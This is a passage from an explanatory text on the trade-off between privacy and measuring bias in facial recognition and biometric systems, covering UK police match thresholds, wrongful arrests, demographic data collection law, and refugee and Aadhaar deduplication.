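The third approach was to ask a government for images of faces. In 2018, CloudWalk, a company based in Guangzhou, agreed to provide Zimbabwe with a national facial recognition system. Amy Hawkins reported in *Foreign Policy* that Zimbabwe would in return send CloudWalk images of its citizens' faces, possibly millions of them, so that the company could train its model on darker skin. Zimbabweans had no say in the deal, and later public reporting did not establish whether any images reached China, or how many.

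This agreement was intrusive in a way that IBM's dataset was not, because Zimbabweans would have supplied faces to improve a system that their own government could then use to watch them. A Flickr user's picture in a training set cannot come up as a match. The company could also have sold the improved model to police in other countries. People disagree about whether anyone benefits from becoming easier for the police to recognise. The programmer Nabil Hassein objects to such inclusion, while the researcher Alice Xiang defends representative data. Companies that want diverse faces can now use photographs of consenting people or synthetic images.

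### Raising the threshold in Britain

A police force can change its match threshold without collecting more photographs of faces. The best evidence on what this achieves comes from the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the United Kingdom. It holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people police have detained, and officers run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test.

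The National Physical Laboratory tested the database's software, made by the German company Cognitec, with photographs of 401 people. Most were actors and extras, and the rest were teenage police cadets. All had given informed consent. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. In some searches the person's own photograph was in the database, so the software should have found it. In others it was not, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive.

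| Match threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

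At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a Black man and 0.1% for a White woman. The test included only 60 Black women, so the true rate for Black women could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%, but even the lower end is far above the rate for White women.

Raising the threshold to 0.85 removed most of these errors. False positives fell from 27 to 2 per thousand searches for people who were not in the database, while misses rose from 10 to 26 per thousand searches for people who were. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test, but the software missed 13% of the Black people it should have found, 9% of the White people and 2% of the Asian people. The strictest setting therefore replaced a gap between groups in false positives with a gap in false negatives. When a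 search misses a guilty person, the harm may fall on that person's victims.

Who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would head the list of false candidates if the probe images matched the ethnic and gender balance of arrests. White men made up 69% of arrests in its figures, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be only 29% of the false top candidates. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and would be 27% of the false top candidates, while Black women made up 1% and would be 9%. These shares assume the laboratory's evenly divided database and would change with the real one, which has a different composition.

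Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher match threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

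At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean 3,500 searches with a lead instead of 14,000. The fall is much larger than the laboratory's results would suggest, since even at 0.90 the software found more than nine in ten of the people it should have. One explanation is that most of the lost leads were false. Another is that the laboratory used sharp, well-lit photographs, while police often have a blurred still from a street camera, which gets a lower score even when the match is right. Both are probably partly true, but only the second would mean the forces were right to complain.

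The police could review past searches that led to a confirmed identification and count how many of those matches a stricter threshold would have excluded. This would require good records but no new photographs. According to CaraComp, the police inspectorate found in 2026 that officers do not always log their searches.

The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office has said that at the police's setting the software finds the right person, if that person is in the database, in over 99% of searches. Judging by the laboratory's figures, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the gap between groups is wide.

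The public and the regulators learned of these findings late. The first draft dates from March 2024 and the final report from April 2025, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), but the Home Office did not publish the results until December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the data protection regulator had heard of the bias only the week before and was disappointed, given its regular contact with the Home Office. The association of police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, knew of no harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

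### The replacement software

Better software can improve the trade-off by separating the scores of true matches more cleanly from those of strangers. The police use a 2020 version of Cognitec's program, which the company has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An update might therefore have reduced the errors without collecting more photographs of people in Britain, although the supplier still needs photographs of faces to train its software.

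The Home Office chose instead to buy a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The department's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests concludes that the algorithm can search accurately at settings where performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups. By November 2026, the department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) was describing the algorithm as "without bias".

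That goes further than the test result. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, and a test on a few hundred people can miss a real gap. With the old software at a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences, even though the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people. Across hundreds of thousands of searches a year, a gap of that size would affect many people.

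The new algorithm has also been delayed. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try it in police work early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the department expected it to be fully operational that year. The Home Office now says that forces can start to introduce it in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs first heard about the bias.

### Whose photographs the police search

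The laboratory's false positive rates come from a search of 180,000 photographs, but the real database is more than a hundred times as large. If every comparison with a stranger has the same small probability p of scoring above the threshold, and the database holds N photographs, then

chance matches per search ≈ p × N

The false positive rates at a given threshold could therefore be much higher in the real database than in the test. The formula is only a rough guide, because some faces resemble many others and some suppliers adjust their scores for the size of the database.

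A search can find the right person only if that person is in the database, so a larger database can find more offenders. Suppose a force searches 2 million custody photographs, the offender is among them in half of all cases, and p, the chance that a photograph of someone else matches, is one in ten million. If the software never misses an offender who is in the database, a hundred searches will find 50 offenders and produce about 20 chance matches. The force then adds 38 million driving licence photographs, so that the database includes the offender in 95 cases out of 100. A hundred searches will now find 95 offenders and produce about 400 chance matches. False matches, which were fewer than half as numerous as true ones, now outnumber them by about four to one.

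Each additional photograph adds the same risk of a chance match, but some photographs are more likely than others to show the offender. A person with several burglary convictions is much more likely to be the burglar in the footage than a driver picked at random. The force could raise the match threshold to bring the chance matches back down to 20, but it would then miss some offenders whom the larger database was meant to help catch.

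Searching a larger database also turns up closer lookalikes. The stranger who looks most like the thief in a database of 40 million people will usually look more like him than the closest match among 2 million, which makes it harder for an officer to notice that the match is wrong.

British police hold many photographs that they should have deleted. The High Court ruled in 2012 that forces were keeping custody images unlawfully, because they treated people with and without convictions the same way. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports that, years later, the biometrics commissioner warned that forces still held millions of images of people they had never charged, and could still use them in face searches. A Home Office review in 2017 advised forces to review their images regularly. But Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing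 personal data of suspects after they're cleared* reports that inspections of 17 forces over two years found that 11 waited for individuals to request deletion instead. Many forces struggled because the work was largely manual.

A November 2026 report on police facial recognition searches by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), which inspects the police in England and Wales, again found custody images that forces should have deleted. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Police may therefore compare someone they once arrested by mistake, and whose picture they kept, with hundreds of thousands of suspects a year.

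For people released without charge, at least, the police could reduce both intrusion and false matches by deleting their photos, because someone whose photo isn't in the database can't come up as a match. But searches would also miss the few who later commit a crime.

### Wrongful arrests and the checks before them

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The state police had run a facial recognition search on a poor still from the shop's camera, and it returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Detectives then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had only watched the footage, and she picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours without having checked where he was on the day of the theft.

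Three years later the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. The software had matched footage to a 2015 police photograph of her, and the victim then picked her from a photo lineup. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019 over a theft at a hotel, although he had been in another town about 30 miles away at the time.

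Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer of the *Washington Post* counted eight such arrests in the United States in *Arrested by AI* (2025). They concluded that police could have ruled out most of the eight people before arresting them by doing basic work, such as checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up fingerprints and DNA. They also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence. More cases have emerged since. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent almost six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota before bank records showed that she had been at home.

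In all these cases, the arrest depended on a person failing to check the match. The software is supposed to return people who look like the suspect, and some of them will always be innocent. Even an algorithm that was equally accurate for all races would have given somebody's name to detectives who did not ask for an alibi. But the algorithm matters too, because if a search wrongly names Black people more often, careless checking will harm them more often. Most of the eight people in the *Post*'s count were Black.

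The checks on a match can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the software picks the closest lookalike from millions of photographs, and a witness then sees that picture beside five others of people who resemble the thief less. The witness will probably choose it, but that choice adds little evidence because it mostly repeats the software's comparison. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that officers would not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They need separate evidence that connects the person to the crime.

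Gathering separate evidence also intrudes on privacy. An officer checking where a candidate was at the time of the crime may request phone or bank records, and if the match is wrong, these belong to an innocent person. This is a much smaller harm than a night in a cell, and it affects a few candidates rather than the thousands of people whose faces a larger training set would require. Still, each false positive that a better threshold prevents spares someone an investigation as well as an arrest.

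The British government has relied heavily on human checks. Responding to the laboratory's findings, the Home Office stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine every potential match, and that police must always look for other evidence. The laboratory had not tested how well these checks work. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

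The inspectorate's report of November 2026 gave the first detailed picture. Some investigators did not know that a face match was intelligence rather than evidence, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) recounts. Others acted on a possible match without making enough further enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, which made the results less reliable. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and the checks meant to compensate for this were weak.

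### The legal framework of 2026

The inspectors also concluded that no comprehensive law governs these searches, which makes it harder for forces to know what they are allowed to do. A week earlier, on 4 November 2026, the government had announced that it would introduce one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and a single independent regulator to replace and extend the existing regulators.

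The regulator will be able to seek a court injunction to stop a police force that breaks the rules from using facial recognition. The government also plans a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses such as shops. Any system the police use will have to pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. South Wales Police had already lost the Bridges case in 2020, partly because it had not done enough to check its software for bias.

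William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks how the law will define necessary and proportionate use, who will judge whether a particular technology is acceptable, and whether the regulator will have enough money and expertise. The government intends to put the framework into a Police Reform Bill, which it had not introduced when Webster wrote on 17 November.

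The government's announcement also does not specify who will supply the faces for the bias tests. The laboratory needed 401 volunteers who stated their age, gender and ethnicity, and custody photographs of about 116,000 other people, sorted by gender and ethnicity. Even with that many faces, it could not tell whether the smaller gaps between groups were real.

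## Collecting race, sex and other traits to measure errors

Unlike the laboratory that tested the police software, many organisations that use predictive models have no record of people's ethnicity or other traits.

Suppose the clerks at the benefits office had never recorded who belonged to the minority. The manager would still know that the system had wrongly flagged 110 of 10,000 honest applicants. But the minority's false positive rate could be anything from zero, if all 110 came from the majority, to 11%, if all 110 came from the minority. Asking those 110 people which group they belong to would not be enough to calculate the rate, because the manager would also need to know how many honest minority applicants the system had not flagged. The office therefore has to ask about group membership mostly from people who were not wrongly flagged, and who gain nothing themselves by answering.

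### How many labelled people a test needs

A test needs more labels when errors are rarer. Suppose the true false positive rates are 0.1% for one group and 0.2% for another. A tester who samples 1,000 honest people from each group can expect one false positive in the first and two in the second. Samples of this size will show no gap, or a gap in the wrong direction, about two times in five.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed from each group:

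n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The factor 7.85 follows from the conventional requirements that the test detect a real gap 80% of the time and report a gap only 5% of the time when there is none.

| True error rates | People needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

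The second rate is twice the first in every row, but the test needs about ten times as many people each time errors become ten times rarer. This makes a more accurate model harder to check. The benefits office gets only 1,000 honest minority applicants a year, so if it cut its false positive rates to 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need more than 16 years of labelled records to show that a gap remained. By then it would have labelled about 165,000 people to detect a gap that causes one extra wrongful suspension a year. That is a poor reason to record everybody's ethnicity. A police force that runs hundreds of thousands of searches a year has a much better reason, because the same gap would harm far more people.

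### The faces that South Wales Police deleted

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events. Cameras on vans and poles scanned everyone who passed, and software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. Otherwise, the system immediately deleted the face image and its template. The force may have scanned half a million faces, nearly all of people not suspected of anything.

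Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, says that police facial recognition cameras scanned his face twice. He sued and lost in 2019, but won on appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The appeal ruling rests partly on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might affect people of different races and sexes. The duty covers how a body makes decisions, not their outcomes, so Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The force had to take reasonable steps to find out whether it was, and to obtain any relevant information it lacked. The lower court had rejected this part of the claim because there was no evidence that the software was biased. The appeal judges said this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty is meant to make authorities check for effects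 they might otherwise overlook.

A police constable, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 of the force's alerts, of which 208 were false. He classed 98.5% of the people in the false alerts as "white north European", along with 98% of those in the true ones, and saw no sign of bias. But nobody could determine the race of the people who had walked past without setting off an alert, because the system had deleted their faces. If 98.5% of the crowd was white, the software made false alerts equally often for white people and everyone else. If 99.5% was white, other people ran three times the risk of a false alert that white people did, and if 94% was white, they ran about a quarter of the risk. The Court of Appeal accepted that deleting the faces, a privacy safeguard, prevented the force from having this information, but held that the force still needed to test the software for bias.

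The force also relied on its supplier, NEC. A manager there said that the training set contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges found the secrecy understandable but held that a public authority cannot delegate its equality duty to a supplier. Even full disclosure might have revealed little about bias, since a group's share of the training set is often a poor guide to its error rate. An officer checked every match, but this did not help the force's case, because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

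Keeping the faces instead of deleting them would have been a bad way to test the software. The force would have had to store pictures of half a million people and have somebody guess each person's ethnicity. Volunteers who state their own ethnicity and walk past the same cameras would provide better data with much less intrusion on privacy. The judges declared that the force had breached the equality duty, data protection law and the right to respect for private life, but they did not ask it to keep anyone's picture.

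### American agencies that could not check themselves

In the United States, the same conflict affects most of the federal government. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the personal information that agencies may collect and share with one another, and the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 slows them down when they want to add a question to a form. In January 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes treated racial and other groups equally, and many found they could not do so. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, read all 25 of the plans agencies had published in response. In 21, the agency cited missing demographic data as an obstacle, and 13 of the 25 included at most a partial or generic proposal for getting it.

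Gupta and colleagues also examined ten large agencies that handle claims such as tax refunds and food aid. None systematically collected demographic data that it could link to programme results. The housing department recorded race only for people who received its disaster grants, so nobody could tell whether it turned down some groups more often. Tax officials said the law prevented them from obtaining racial data from the Census Bureau to link to tax records.

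The food stamp programme had to report the race of its beneficiaries but could not make them state it. Until about 2021, if an applicant left the question blank, the official handling the case guessed their race by looking at them. Staff in the agriculture department's county offices did the same for farm subsidies, although a 2011 departmental rule prohibited it. This was bad for both accuracy and privacy, because the file contained an unreliable record of something the person had chosen not to disclose.

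Privacy law was only one cause. Agencies also had old computer systems and too few staff, and some lenders and employers objected to reporting demographic data even after regulators had offered substantial protections. Gupta and colleagues found evidence that in some instances they objected because they feared lawsuits or bad publicity if the data revealed discrimination. It is hard to say how much data agencies would have collected under a looser privacy law. The public seemed willing, since almost all of the 531 responses to a government consultation favoured collecting or sharing more. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main pressure on agencies to try to collect more data.

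### What practitioners at companies say

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of them American technology companies. The interviewees worked on unfairness in models or knew the rules on demographic data, and almost all described access to such data as a significant barrier. Their companies usually knew customers' age and gender but rarely their race, except in hiring, healthcare and some financial services. One interviewee said that people ask where the data on race is at every assessment.

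Several interviewees explained that collecting the data could increase a company's legal risk. If a company finds an error gap and has no plan to fix it, the measurement may become evidence against it in court. A company that never measures has no such finding to disclose. Some also expected customers to react badly. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves to help diversify search results, the users worried about what the team would then stop showing them.

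American lenders have to record race for mortgages but are nearly barred from doing so for other credit. For those other loans, lenders in the study estimated applicants' race statistically. A separate compliance team tested each finished model and sent it back if it discriminated, and the engineers never saw the racial data. Withholding the data protects applicants, but it leaves engineers with little idea of how their models affect different groups. Hospitals had the least difficulty getting demographic data, because they often need it for treatment anyway.

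The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, mailing lists and LinkedIn, and chose people who knew the subject. The interviews are good evidence of why companies don't collect data, but not of how common each reason is.

### What can happen to people who give the labels

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe the risks of disclosing a trait so that somebody can check for bias. The most direct risk is exposure. An employer or landlord who learns someone's religion or sexuality can discriminate on that basis, and a government can use country of birth and language to find people to deport. Removing names does not always prevent exposure, since a few other details may be enough to identify a member of a small group.

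A label may also be wrong, or right for one purpose and wrong for another. Someone may tick one racial category on a form while strangers see them as belonging to another. If a clerk treats people worse because of how they look, a test that relies on self-reported race may miss it. A test that uses a category as broad as "Asian American and Pacific Islander" might not show that a model works well for Chinese Americans but badly for Samoans. Being classified can itself hurt transgender people and others whose identity does not fit the form.

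The third risk is that an organisation uses the data for something people did not expect. The American government built a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to estimate which prisoners might reoffend and to choose rehabilitation programmes for them. In March 2020, officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it when deciding who could serve their sentence at home during the pandemic. Some prisoners may have benefited, but nobody had collected the data for that purpose.

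Other risks affect whole communities, including people who disclosed nothing. If enough members of a group share their data, a company can infer the same traits in others who behave similarly. Collecting data in the name of fairness can also justify more surveillance of groups that governments already watch closely. People may respond by withholding information. Many users of the dating app Grindr stopped stating their HIV status after learning that the app had shared it with analytics firms.

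Andrus and Villeneuve don't rule out collecting demographic data, but they point out that whoever holds the data usually also decides what counts as fair, and that a company might adjust its model until one measure looks good without treating anybody better. In some cases the greater harm comes from using the system at all, and looking for differences in its error rates between groups draws attention away from that harm.

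### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

In the European Union, the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and other sensitive traits, which it calls special categories, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, which partly explains why companies tend to have data on them but not on race. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 added an exception that let developers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, use special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

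The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and keeps six conditions, on top of everything the GDPR already requires:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The benefits office would have to explain, for example, why it could not use invented applicants.
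2. The organisation restricts reuse by technical means and applies up-to-date security, including the replacement of names with codes.
3. Only authorised staff who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. Nobody outside the organisation receives the data or has access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
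6. Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth and fifth conditions make it harder to measure errors well. Read strictly, the fourth would prevent a company from giving an outside auditor the records needed to check its results. The fifth limits reuse of the labels, so the organisation would have to collect them again if a gap in error rates returned after the developer updated the model. The fifth would also be hard to reconcile with keeping labels for 16 years to measure a gap in the rates of very rare errors.

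The main change is who can use the permission. Article 10(5) covered only developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use such systems, as well as developers and users of any other AI system or model. A benefits office that buys its software could now rely on it. The newly covered groups can use the permission only for bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

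The European Commission originally proposed relaxing the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities supported a wider permission in principle but asked lawmakers to restore the stricter wording and limit the extension to cases where bias could do serious harm. Lawmakers largely followed this advice in the final text.

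The new law also postponed the duty that the permission was meant to support. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in other systems. Although many more organisations may now use people's sensitive data to check for bias, few are required to do so yet.

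### Test panels and guesses from names

An organisation can avoid labelling the people it serves by paying volunteers to be tested instead. Some of the companies in Andrus and colleagues' study collected racial data this way, with informed consent and legal review. The intrusion is small and affects people who agreed to it, though the payment can pressure someone who badly needs the money.

Panels give inaccurate results mainly because they are small and unusual. A few hundred volunteers are enough to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, but not between 0.1% and 0.2%. A face recognition test can get more data by comparing each volunteer with thousands of photographs, but a thousand comparisons with one person's face provide less information than one comparison for each of a thousand people. Volunteers may also behave differently from real applicants. Finally, a panel works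 only where the tester knows the right answer. It can be used to test face recognition, because the tester knows who the volunteers are, but not loan decisions, because nobody can know whether a volunteer would have repaid a loan they never received.

American lenders can guess an applicant's race from their name and address, without recruiting volunteers or asking questions. They use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname in the census, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The address triples the odds that the applicant is Black, from 1:1 to 3:1, so the estimated probability is 75%.

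If a lender records only the most likely group, it will get one in four such applicants wrong. Such mistakes usually make a gap look smaller. With two groups of equal size and a fifth of the labels in each swapped at random, true error rates of 1% and 2% would appear as 1.2% and 1.8%. But the method tends to label Black people in mostly White neighbourhoods as White, so its mistakes are not random. If these people have higher incomes than other Black applicants, the remaining people it labels as Black will be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and a gap in loan refusals may look larger than it is. The method also cannot distinguish groups that the census combines, such as Chinese Americans and Samoans.

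People whose traits are inferred have no chance to refuse or to correct a mistake, though inference may seem less intrusive because nobody has to answer a question. Andrus and Villeneuve consider inference among the riskiest methods for both accuracy and privacy. Some of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees thought that estimating a group's overall make-up, without labelling anyone in it, might meet part of the objection. That seems defensible as a first check for a large gap, but it would be a weak basis for declaring that no gap exists.

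### Measuring gaps without seeing individual answers

A trusted third party can hold the traits so that the organisation never sees them. A lender, for example, sends its decisions under code numbers, and the third party links them to race data it already has and returns only the error rate for each group. The American Social Security Administration works in a similar way with census surveys. People don't have to answer new questions, but some records will be linked to the wrong person and others will not be linked at all. Linking also combines information that people gave to two different bodies, and creates another place from which it can leak. If a group has only three members, even its error rate may reveal something about them. Gupta and colleagues favour a national service that would link records temporarily, for statistics only, without keeping a permanent central database.

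Cryptographic techniques known as secure multiparty computation can reduce the need for trust. Suppose each applicant's answer is 1 for the minority and 0 for the majority. A minority applicant's phone picks a random number, say 734, and sends it to one server, then sends −733 to another. Neither number reveals the answer by itself, but they add up to 1. Each server adds up the numbers it has received from everyone the system wrongly flagged, and the sum of the two totals is the number of minority members among them. The servers do the same for all honest applicants, and the office can then calculate the minority's false positive rate.

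The method adds no error of its own, although some people may still refuse to answer or answer falsely. The privacy protection fails if the two servers share what they have received, or if the office can request a total for a single person. The servers therefore need to reject requests about very small groups.

The simplest protection is to randomize some of the answers. Each applicant secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they state their group truthfully. On tails, they toss again and give whichever answer the second toss determines. About a quarter of the answers will be false, so no single answer proves which group a person belongs to. The office knows how often the tosses produce a false answer and can correct the averages for it, but the result is much less precise. With two groups of equal size and error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 94,000 people from each group, four times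 the 23,500 it would need if everyone answered truthfully.

None of these techniques gives people a say in which categories a test uses, or in what happens after it finds a gap. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest that groups pool their data in a cooperative or trust, which would decide who may use the data and for what. Some Indigenous peoples in the United States already run their own data collection, and have rejected the outside rule that defines tribal membership by "blood quantum", or share of ancestry. But a company that does not have to measure its errors has little reason to negotiate with a trust. And if a trust paid for data, poorer people might be the most willing to join.

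## Biometric registration of refugees and aid recipients

People who depend on food aid have even less power to bargain over their data. Many refugees arrive without documents, so UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, often records their fingerprints, irises and faces to work out who has already registered. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, manages aid for over 50 million people through its own registration system, according to *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

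Aid agencies worry that some people will register twice to draw two rations, or collect food with someone else's card. They also risk turning away people who are entitled to food. When someone registers, software compares them with everyone already on the list, a check called deduplication. When they come to collect food, it usually compares them only with their own stored record.

The same kind of matching error harms different people at registration and at food distribution. A false positive at registration makes an honest newcomer appear to be registering twice, but at distribution it lets an impostor take someone else's ration. A false negative at registration lets one person register twice, but at distribution it turns away someone who is entitled to food.

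### Why larger populations need more body data

To deduplicate a register of N people, the software has to compare

N(N − 1) / 2

pairs. One million people make about 500 billion pairs. If the software falsely matches one pair of strangers in a billion, it will report about 500 false pairs, which a small team can check by hand. If it falsely matches one pair in a million, it will report about 500,000. Doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a false match rate that is good enough for one camp may be useless for a country.

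The best public measurements come from India, where the Unique Identification Authority (UIDAI) has issued residents a number called Aadhaar since 2010. Comparing 1.2 billion people with one another would produce 720 million false matches even if only one comparison in a billion were wrong. A government committee warned in 2009 that nobody had adequately analysed scaling from fifty million people to a billion, as *Aadhaar and Biometrics* (2016) recounts. UIDAI decided to record each person's face, ten fingerprints and both irises.

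*Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*, by Nadhamuni, who was UIDAI's head of technology, gives the system's error rates when its database held 84 million people. In 4 million searches, the system wrongly reported 2,309 newcomers as already enrolled, or about one in 1,700. Each search compared a newcomer with all 84 million people, so the rate was roughly seven false matches per trillion comparisons. The system missed 11 of 32,000 duplicates.

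Mathews calculated in *biometric identification* what that rate would mean as the database grew. Among the first 100 million people to enrol, the system would report about 534,000 matches, 34,000 of them false. Among the last 100 million of 1.2 billion, it would report 1.28 million matches, 780,000 of them false, so most of the people flagged as duplicates by then would be honest. A later article, *Flaws in the UIDAI Process* (Mathews, 2016), estimated that one resident in 121 would match somebody else.

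UIDAI replied in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) that Mathews had made serious mathematical errors and ignored how the system operated. The second objection has some merit, because UIDAI's staff review matches by hand before refusing anyone a number. UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* put the number of these reviews at about 570 a day when a million people were enrolling daily. At the same false match rate and pace of enrolment, a database of 1.2 billion people would require about 8,200 a day. Mathews's figures therefore predict the reviewers' workload better than they predict how many people end up without a number.

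Most aid programmes are much smaller. A population of 830,000, about the number of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, contains 344 billion possible pairs of people, and at India's rate the software would falsely match two or three of them. An agency could accept a rate a hundred times as high and have only about 240 false matches to check. It might achieve that rate with fewer fingerprints or without iris scans. But if ten agencies with a million people each merge their registers, the number of pairs rises tenfold, which adds to the pressure to collect more data from each person.

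### Combining faces, fingerprints and irises

Suppose that face, fingerprint and iris checks each falsely match one pair of strangers in 10,000, and that the system reports a duplicate only if every check it uses finds a match. If the errors are independent, the system's false match rate is the product of the individual rates.

| Measures that must match | False match rate | False pairs among 1 million people |
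|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 in 10,000 | 50 million |
| Face and fingerprints | 1 in 100 million | 5,000 |
| Face, fingerprints and irises | 1 in a trillion | 0.5 |

This strict rule also misses more real duplicates. If each measure fails to match 2% of people who return, a system that needs all three to match will miss about 6%. Many systems therefore add up the similarity scores, so that a very close match on the irises can make up for a smudged fingerprint. In a 2010 UIDAI pilot that compared the scans of 40,000 people, mostly in rural areas, irises and fingerprints together were more than ten times as accurate as either alone.

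Fingerprint and iris errors are not fully independent. Nadhamuni reports that 2.9% of people enrolled in India had poor fingerprint scans and 3.0% had poor iris scans. If the two problems were unrelated, about 0.09% of people would have both, but 0.23% did, more than twice as many. Old age can wear down fingerprints and cloud the eyes, and a careless operator may take bad scans of both.

False matches on different devices may also be linked. Mathews multiplied the error rates that the manufacturers specified for each device, which gives the expected rate of false matches if the devices' errors are independent. False matches in the field were almost six times as common. Poor scanning conditions could also explain the difference, and Mathews had to guess UIDAI's matching rule because UIDAI had not published it.

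UIDAI (2012) said its system could not capture usable biometrics from 0.14% of people, or about 1.7 million in a population of 1.2 billion. UIDAI's policy was to enrol them anyway, after comparing their names and other details and checking for fraud by hand. In its pilot, older people and manual workers took longer to enrol, and older people needed more help from operators. Children aged four to fifteen were as easy to tell apart as adults. But the pilot repeated its scans after three weeks, so it could not show whether a child's fingerprints would still match years later.

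Extra biometric measures therefore help people whose bodies are hard to scan, but they intrude more on everybody else. In a camp of 830,000 people with India's rates, about 24,000 would have poor fingerprints, but only about 1,900 would have both poor fingerprints and poor irises. The agency could scan only those 24,000 people's irises, but then someone who registered with good fingerprints and came back with damaged ones would have no earlier iris scan to match.

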